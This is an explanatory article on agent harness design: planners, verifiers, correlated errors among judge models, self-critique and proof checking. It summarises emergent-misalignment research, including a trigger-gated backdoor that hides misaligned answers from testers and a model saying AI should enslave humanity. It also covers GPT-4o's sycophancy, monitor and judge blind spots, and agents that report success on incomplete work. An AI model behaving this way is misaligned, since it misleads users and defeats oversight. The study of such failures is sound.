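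Agents make this harder because their runs are long. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, that typical runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-repair setup, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information about the whole run. If a wrong tool call near the start causes the run to fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

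Some of these errors average out over many runs, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that estimates remain noisy when a method gives every token the same signal. More data of the same kind won't always help. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the billing agent restarts the test database and the suite then passes. The restart saved the run if the database had crashed but wasted time if it was working, and the transcript may look identical in both cases. To find out which happened, the developer has to restore the earlier state and continue without the restart.

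The lack of separate credit also lets one function compensate for another. Let q be the share of runs in which the model makes a faulty plan, and c the share of those faults that its own checking catches and repairs. If nothing else goes wrong, the share of successful runs is

S = 1 − q(1 − c)

Suppose 40% of plans are faulty and the model catches half the faults, so 80% of runs succeed. Reducing the faulty plans to 30% would raise success by 5 percentage points. If the model instead catches 95% of the faults, 98% of runs succeed, and the same improvement in planning adds only half a point. As checking improves, the reward depends less on the plan. If the model catches every fault, every attempt succeeds and GRPO no longer trains it to plan better.

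The billing company would see a 98% success rate and no sign that two plans in five are faulty. It might find out only when it limits the length of runs to save money, which leaves the model less room to check its work.

Separate models trained on a shared outcome reward could develop the same habit, so shared weights aren't the cause. But with a separate planner, the company could collect 100 plans, find the 40 faulty ones and try another planner. It could also ask a single model for a plan and inspect it, but any retraining to improve the plans would also affect the weights used for checking.

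### Narrow training with broad effects

Gradient studies use small models. Evidence from larger ones comes mostly from changes that developers or researchers made for one purpose but that also affected other behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the best-known case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security holes without telling the user. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humanity.

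The researchers called this emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In an agent, writing code is the executor's job, while giving advice and judging whether something is harmful are closer to the critic's. If the executor and critic had been separate models, training the executor on insecure code could not have changed the critic's weights.

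The control experiments show that the effect depends on the content of the training. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, according to the summary of the work in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study. Neither did fine-tuning on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was insecure with or without that request, so the model must have learned something from the context in which it wrote the code. A developer therefore can't predict what will spread by looking only at which skill the examples train.

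*Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers' original paper, describes another experiment in which models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Their misaligned answers also appeared only with the trigger. An operator who tested such a model's judgement without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong.

These experiments used chat questions and didn't measure an agent's planning or criticism. According to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads. The researchers selected the questions behind the 20% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. But the comparison with the original model on the same questions leaves little doubt that training on one task changed the model's behaviour on others.

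OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

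The automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good before the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the damage, and on April 28 began restoring the previous version of the whole model, which took about a day.

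A mixture of rewards caused the flattery in this case, and OpenAI did not publish measurements of how the weights changed. OpenAI could edit the prompt separately, but the model had no separate part responsible for flattery that could be removed. Going back to the earlier model therefore meant losing the update's improvements along with the flattery.

### Does a written plan still govern what the agent does?

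A model that plans and acts in one stream can still write down its plan, and an operator might hope to control the agent by reading or editing that text. This works only if the model follows the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

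They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model acted step by step without declaring a plan. In the second, it chose a kind of plan, wrote the plan out, and then acted step by step with that text as input. In the third, the harness enforced the plan's structure. For a hierarchical plan, for example, one part of the program divided the task into subgoals, sent each to a worker and combined the results.

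A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps of its written plan in order, allowing other actions in between. On household tasks, software repairs and Mind2Web, 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model. On WebArena, 42% to 68% did. The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, at most 21% of those with six or seven, and none with more than ten.

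The table shows the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Tasks | Runs that kept to the written plan | Success, no plan | Success, plan as text | Success, enforced hierarchical plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| Software repairs | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 53.7% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

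Writing a plan made little difference to success when nothing enforced it, and on two of the four sets the model did slightly worse with a plan. Enforcing a hierarchical plan helped on three sets, by a wide margin on the household tasks. Part of that gain may come from the type of plan, because the model chose the type itself when plans weren't enforced. But even the least successful type of enforced plan on the household tasks, a fixed plan with no revision, had a 55.6% success rate.

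An operator also could not have picked out the failures by reading the plans. Another model rated plan quality on a scale from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's unenforced plans for household tasks scored 2.84, as high as any of its enforced plans, although fewer than half of the unenforced runs succeeded. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the same task was no higher than 0.18 in any arrangement.

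The measure of whether a run kept to its plan is rough. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only moderately better than chance would predict (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. The program would also count a sensible change of plan as a failure to follow the plan. For example, if the billing agent's plan is to correct the shared rounding function and the agent then discovers that the sales-tax code uses it, the agent ought to change course.

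The experiment also doesn't show that joint training causes the deviations, because Oota and colleagues didn't compare a model trained on all the functions with separate models trained for each. In both arrangements with a plan, the same model planned and acted. The difference was that one harness merely showed the model its plan, while the other used the plan to decide what happened next. An operator can therefore rely on editing a written plan to change what the agent does only if the harness enforces the plan. If the billing company adds "check all callers of the function" to a plan that the model can ignore, the company still has to look at the run to find out whether the model checked them.

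### Can anyone find the functions inside the weights?

When one model learns several functions, one of them can still be concentrated in a small part of its weights. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that self-verification depended on a surprisingly small part of the model they studied. They used DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero to train a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, in which it must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20. After each attempt, it writes whether the result matches the target.

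Because of this regular format, the researchers knew exactly where the model checked its work. They searched its 576 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text, and found 33 that attended to the target number when the model reached a correct answer. They then switched off these heads, and randomly chosen ones for comparison, in 300 problems that the model had originally solved and verified. With all 33 off, the model almost always failed to recognise its correct answers and kept searching. Switching off just three of the 33 had nearly the same effect.

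The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated correct attempts from incorrect ones. When they added this direction to that activity, the model could declare success without having found a solution, or fail to recognise a solution it had found.

This is good evidence that training functions together doesn't always dissolve the boundaries between them. Before any reinforcement learning, the original model relied on similar heads when the researchers gave it examples of the game. Switching off the same three heads had a weaker effect in that model, so the training probably strengthened and concentrated a mechanism that already existed.

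In a larger and more general model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 of 1,920 attention heads, about 18%, to get a similar effect. Even then, the model usually called a correct answer wrong at first and then corrected itself, so some other part of it could evidently check answers too.

The arithmetic game is also an easy case because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. Checking the billing repair requires knowing that other code may depend on the rounding function, and the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. Lee and colleagues think models may use similar internal directions for this kind of checking, but say it is less obvious where to look for them.

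Finding a function inside a model also doesn't make it replaceable. A module has a stated input and output, but Lee and colleagues had to infer both for the three heads. To replace the heads with a stronger verifier, a developer would need to know what information they receive, what the later layers expect from them, and what else they contribute to, and would then need new weights that fit all of this. Lee and colleagues disabled the function but didn't try to replace it. They also found that switching off other sets of heads could stop the checking, and concluded that they had identified a critical component but not the full mechanism.

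Knowing where the function is could be useful even if developers can't replace it. Lee and colleagues see their work as a step towards monitoring a model's internal activity. If such a monitor detected internal signs that the billing agent's edit might be wrong when the agent was about to report success, someone could stop the run. To make the model act on those signs itself, the developer would still have to retrain the weights that also plan and write the code.

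## Is a model's own checking as good as a separate verifier's?

An operator who can't replace a model's own checking has to decide how much to rely on it. That depends largely on how many mistakes the checker shares with the model that did the work. The operator can arrange the check in four ways.

| Arrangement | How it checks the billing repair | What it shares with the author |
|---|---|---|
| Same stream | The model reviews its edit before reporting success | Weights, and everything in the transcript |
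| Fresh call | The harness sends the edit to the same model in a new conversation | Weights |
| Different model | The harness sends the edit to another developer's model | Possibly training data and methods |
| Program | The harness runs the test suite | Nothing, unless the author wrote the tests |

The exception in the last row matters for VeriMAP, where the planner writes the checks. Xu and colleagues counted about 14 Python checks per task on the harder programming problems. If the planner misread a task, all of them could enforce the same misreading.

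Suppose an agent produces 100 results and 10 are wrong. A verifier that misses 20% of the wrong results accepts 2 of them, while one that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% accepts 6. If neither rejects any correct results, about 2% of the results accepted by the first verifier are wrong, compared with 6% for the second.

Repeating the check only helps with errors that the model sometimes catches. Suppose 4 of the 10 wrong results contain an error the model never recognises, and it misses the errors in the other 6 a third of the time. A single pass lets through those 4 and, on average, 2 of the others. If the harness runs eight passes and blocks a result after any rejection, it stops almost all of the other 6 but still lets the same 4 through. To catch those 4, the operator needs a checker that can recognise the errors this model can't.

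### How many errors do models share?

An operator can replace one judge model with another, as in the household-task experiment, but a model from another company is less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

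Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they accounted for company and architecture. They note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about more capable models.

A judge model that uses its own answers as the answer key will mark a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judges in this study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

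Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in newer models. They asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each agreed with the reference choice 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

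If two judges each have an error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, both judges are wrong about 4.8% of the time. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. That is as bad as the poor verifier in the example above, even though the two judges come from different companies.

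Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between pairs. The three frontier judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5. These figures describe how much independent evidence the votes contain, and don't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the group's effective size, but the larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An operator shouldn't choose a much weaker judge just because it makes different mistakes.

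Some of the overlap may come from wrong reference labels, because accurate judges would all disagree with them. When the researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among the small judges barely changed. This result is less reassuring for the frontier judges, because a few bad labels could account for much of an 8% error rate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. It lists similar training and disagreement among human raters as possible causes, but concludes that its data can't separate them.

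### The early experiments on self-critique

In 2023 and 2024, asking a model to check its own answer often lowered its accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school mathematics had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense had fallen from 75.8% to 41.8%.

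When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, the scores rose to 97.5% and 89.7%. Nobody has the correct answers in real use, and some of the improvement on the multiple-choice test came from extra guesses. But the comparison shows that the models replaced good answers because they couldn't tell which ones were right.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on problems that a program can check with certainty. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the objects and actions. The table shows how many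 of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each task.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names an error | Program checks 25 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Self-checking failed in graph colouring mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct colourings, so the agent kept discarding them until it ran out of rounds. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The calculation with 100 results left out this kind of error. Blocksworld was an exception, where self-checking helped, though much less than the program did.

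The last column suggests that the program's check of each answer mattered more than its feedback. GPT-4 did well when it simply answered the same question repeatedly and the program picked out a correct answer. Specific feedback had a clear advantage only in Blocksworld.

These results support the design proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). A language model suggests a plan and a set of critics examines it. The critics that check correctness have to be reliable programs, such as VAL, which steps through a plan to check that each action is allowed and that the plan reaches the goal. Critics that judge style can be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the process repeats until every correctness critic accepts the plan.

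On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked without feedback from the verifier VAL. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package delivery task. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because VAL can accept a good plan only if the model proposes one. The design guarantees that any plan it returns is valid under the task's formal description, but someone has to write that description correctly.

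### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better planners. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. On harder tasks, up to ten rounds of feedback from an external verifier still improved results substantially.

| Task | o1-preview alone | With external verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
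|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |

The model was also poor at recognising unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal to each. The model identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

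Later results have refuted the claim that language models can't plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems, many far harder than those in the earlier experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, because a language model can return an invalid plan. They didn't test whether Gemini could tell its valid plans from its invalid ones. So an operator could reasonably replace a conventional planner with a model like Gemini but keep the validator.

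### A small model as its own judge

The VReAct pilot by Afoud and Wu, from September 2026, compared program checks with judges that run on the same small model as the agent, using only 47 runs on five questions. The plain ReAct agent answered none of the questions. With program checks, but no planner or judges, it answered four, and a second pass gave identical results.

Program checks produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. A judge produced the ninth, when the agent had returned a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu could later detect that error with three lines of code. Another judge rejected all five plans it received, usually because a plan didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do.

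Afoud and Wu attribute the judges' weakness to blind spots the judges share with the agent. The pilot doesn't test this, because it never used a different model as judge. A model of this size may also be a poor judge of anyone's work. The benefit of the program checks is also uncertain. The agents that had them also had loop controls, such as refusing to repeat an identical search, which could have prevented many of the plain agent's failures.

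Judges seemed more useful in a few informal runs with larger models. The agents in those runs sometimes gave fluent answers that their evidence didn't support, and the judge rejected some of these answers after they had passed every program check. Afoud and Wu suggest using a stronger model as the judge. This needn't cost much, since the judge makes one or two calls per subtask, compared with seven to thirteen for the executor.

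### Training a model to find its own mistakes

The self-critique experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models that their developers hadn't specifically trained to check this kind of work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of training a model to check mathematical proofs. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

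DeepSeek first trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score for invented reasons, so DeepSeek also trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. On a validation set, this raised the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

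The proof-writing model then had to write a proof and an assessment of it. If both had the required format, the reward was

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score for it, and m is the rated quality of the model's assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed and the model scores it as perfect, the reward is 0. If the model explains the flaw accurately, the reward is up to 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model gets the highest reward by finding and correcting its mistakes before it finishes.

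DeepSeek eventually combined both abilities in one model. For the hardest problems, the harness started with 64 proofs and had the same model analyse each one 64 times. The model then used the analyses to write improved proofs, and this repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had passed. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts judged that it also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its attempt.

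This is good evidence that a single set of weights can produce difficult work and judge it well. There is also evidence that some self-correction doesn't need special training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them later in the same output (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). An operator could reasonably rely on a model's own checking when mistakes do little harm, or when no program can judge the work and another model would be much weaker.

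Neither result rules out blind spots. Silver and colleagues chose the errors they inserted, and a model may detect an inserted error more easily than one caused by its own misunderstanding. DeepSeek's strongest results depended on fresh calls, with a harness counting the verdicts, so they don't show that a single check in the same stream is enough. If the model never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 64 analyses will miss it.

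Such a flaw could also get into the training data. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced human scores with automatic ones and counted a proof as correct if none of the model's analyses found a valid fault. In spot checks, the automatic scores agreed well with experts, but nobody could make that comparison on problems too hard for the experts.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a more recent verifier for advanced proofs, which accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes accept it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.1 out of 100, well above that of GPT-5.5-xhigh. The verifier still makes too many errors to guarantee that a proof is correct.

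Models also need outside information to learn to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), one model learns to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, but a reference answer determines whether each judgement earns a reward.

A program can sometimes provide this information instead of human experts. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to label 152,000 steps in proofs written in ordinary language. Training on this data raised a small verifier's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%, while training on an older dataset, PRM800K, raised it to 60.3%. The verifier is still less reliable than Lean, because it labels about a quarter of the steps wrongly.

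### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker can establish a claim about every case, not just the cases someone included in a test suite. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how confident the author was.

Mathematicians relied on this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, Lean's community had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Their announcement expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according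 to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed for such cases: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, whether it exploits a bug in the kernel, and whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Software can answer the first two, and rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel makes an undetected bug much less likely.

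A person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a mistake here produces no error message. The result is a true theorem about something other than what the author intended. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement that many people could inspect. For a new theorem or a company's software, someone has to write the statement and check it.

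Suppose the billing company requires a proof that its code returns the monthly price times the days left, divided by the days in the month and rounded to the nearest cent. For the customer with 21 days left, this gives the expected $20.32. But if the contract counts the day of cancellation as used and the formal statement doesn't, the customer should get only $19.35 for 20 days, and the proof checker would accept code that overpays by 97 cents.

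Learned checkers remain useful for this part of the work, and for proofs in ordinary language. Around the time Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo attempting to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Anthropic combined both kinds of checking for an earlier result on the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. Two of its mathematicians studied Claude's argument, and Claude worked with another employee on a version that Lean could check.

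An operator can run Lean on its own computers, add a second kernel, or keep the same checker when it changes models, whatever the model's weights contain. The billing company can do the same with its test suite. It has to keep both the tests and any formal statement where the agent can't edit them.

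## Do separate planners and evaluators still help as models improve?

A test suite costs little to run, so the billing company has no reason to remove it when a better model becomes available. A separate planner, or a model that reviews the work, uses tokens and time on every task, and a better model may not need it.

In March 2026 Anthropic published a detailed account of this choice. One of its engineers, Rajasekaran, built a harness in which Claude writes complete applications over several hours, then removed parts of the harness as Claude improved.

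### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Rajasekaran started from the problem that Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, so the first experiments were with web pages. A generator wrote a page, then an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored its design, originality, craft and usability, and wrote a critique for the next version.

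The scores generally rose over 5 to 15 versions, though Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, written before any critique, were better than what Claude produced without special instructions. The generator's prompt contained the grading criteria, so part of the improvement came from the criteria rather than the evaluator.

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. He told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The generator, which acted as the executor, built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded each sprint on four criteria. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the sprint failed and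 the generator received detailed comments, so the evaluator was both a verifier and a critic.

Because the specification was deliberately general, the generator and evaluator agreed on a contract before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until both accepted it. One contract, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. For the billing repair, a contract set before the executor's first edit might require that the refund be $20.32, that the sales-tax tests still pass, and that no test file change.

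Separating the evaluator from the generator didn't make it strict. In early runs it found real faults, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to correct them. This took several rounds, but it was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. One likely reason is that telling the evaluator to be suspicious affects only the grading, while telling the generator to be suspicious also affects how it builds.

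Claude filled both roles, so an operator can get this benefit without a second model. The evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features, and it may have overlooked some of the same problems as the generator, as judges often do when both use the same model.

Rajasekaran then compared the full harness with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 for both, and asked each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the player's input. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a richer program with playable games, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

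The comparison used only one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The two runs also attempted different products, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features. A fairer test would give the single agent the same budget, perhaps by running it 20 times and keeping the best program.

### What a better model made unnecessary

Each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and a new model can make that assumption false. Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish work too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the context and pass written notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

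Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the three-part harness by cutting a lot at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then tried removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this second attempt.

| Part | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 | Reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Used | Kept | Without it, the generator built a less ambitious application |
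| Sprints | Used | Removed | The model could work coherently on the whole build |
| Evaluator | After every sprint | Moved to the end | It helped only with work near the limit of what the generator could do alone |

In a later run, the simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked without sprints for more than two of those hours. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round it found that the record button didn't record. The specification had called for such interactive features, but the generator had left them as empty displays.

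Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on easier work. Zhang and Chang's formula for the net benefit of an intervention would predict this, since a better generator leaves fewer failures to correct.

The account is an engineer's report on a few runs, without scores for each removal. Switching to the new model changed the generator and the evaluator together, and Rajasekaran was also rewriting prompts at the time. The account is good evidence that a part can stop being worth keeping within one model generation, but weak evidence about how much each part contributed.

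### Adding the parts one at a time

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Beyond the Model*, measuring the effects of adding components. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives a model little more than a command line, and added components to it separately. They called the result NanoHarness. They tested on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent can run the original to see how it behaves.

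The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when they added each component to the minimal harness.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Compression of old context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
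| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own instructions and a fresh history, that reports back to the main agent. The general subagents followed the usual stages of software development: analysing requirements, designing the architecture, writing code, writing tests and fixing bugs. The task-specific ones studied how the original program behaved, compared the new program's output with that behaviour, and reviewed the work before submission.

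The general division of labour made both models worse, though it resembles the split between planner, executor and verifier that is common in agent designs. Hu and colleagues suggest that it added coordination work and produced documents that didn't fit the task. The number of tool calls doesn't explain the difference between the general and specific subagents. With DeepSeek, the general subagents raised it by 83% and the specific ones by 73%.

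Two of the three task-specific subagents check work, so separate checking may still help strong models when its instructions fit the task. But the experiment added all three together and doesn't show which produced the gain. The researchers also designed the subagents for this kind of task. An operator would have to write its own, such as one that finds all the code calling a billing function.

The small gain from planning is consistent with Rajasekaran's decision to keep the planner. In NanoHarness, the working model plans by keeping a to-do list of up to ten items, which the harness reminds it to update. Rajasekaran's planner was a separate agent that decided what the product should include. A model that already tracks its steps may gain little from a list, but without a separate planner it may still build too little from a one-sentence request.

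The researchers ran all models without extended reasoning. With it, a model might plan well enough on its own to make the list redundant, or it might use the subagents better.

### Smaller gains on repairs, larger ones on open-ended work

Hu and colleagues also compared whole harnesses across models. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the more complex harness OpenHands scored 13.60 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.47 points higher with the later Claude 4 Sonnet.

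Some drop in the benefit of OpenHands is unavoidable, because the better model has fewer failures to fix. With the minimal harness, the older model failed 47.2% of tasks and the newer one 35.1%. OpenHands cut the older model's failures by about 29% and the newer one's by about 16%, so its benefit fell even as a share of the failures it could have fixed.

Both Claude models are old, but the researchers found a similar trend in their own experiments with newer models. They compared the minimal harness with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness, on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 0.6 points, or about two tasks. But among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained almost nothing, which suggests that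 a model also has to be good enough to use a complex harness.

On ProgramBench, the strongest models benefited most from a harness. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.80 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.34, while weaker models didn't gain consistently. Rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas a repair usually affects a few functions. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on repairs, which would reduce how much a harness can help with them.

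If these results carry over to the billing company, a better model should make extra parts less useful for fixing the rounding error but might make them more useful for replacing the whole billing system. Rajasekaran similarly concluded from experience that better models change which harness designs are worth building but don't reduce their number.

A planner's value can also depend on whether the agent already has a verifier. In the small VReAct pilot by Afoud and Wu, an agent with program checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs without a planner, but in only one of ten when a planner was added. The planner split each question into about four subtasks, so the twelve-step limit left about three steps for each. A wrong answer to an early subtask also led to errors in later ones.

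In informal runs with larger models, planning did help agents that had no checks. Afoud and Wu tentatively suggest that a plan mainly keeps such an agent disciplined, and that program checks and loop controls do this more efficiently. But the pilot had no check on whether the subtasks' results fitted together, so it could not send a bad plan back for revision once execution had begun. VeriMAP's gain on hard programming tasks came mostly from this kind of replanning.

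### What operators can add and replace in late 2026

Several agent products now include a separate planner, adviser or reviewer. They differ in who chooses its model and whether its output is binding.

| Product and part | What the operator can change | Can it block work? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `opusplan` planner | The planning and execution models | No |
| Claude Code, advisor | The advisor's model, or whether to have one | No |
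| Codex, Auto-review | The reviewer's policy | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, Rubber Duck | The main model, which determines the critic | No |
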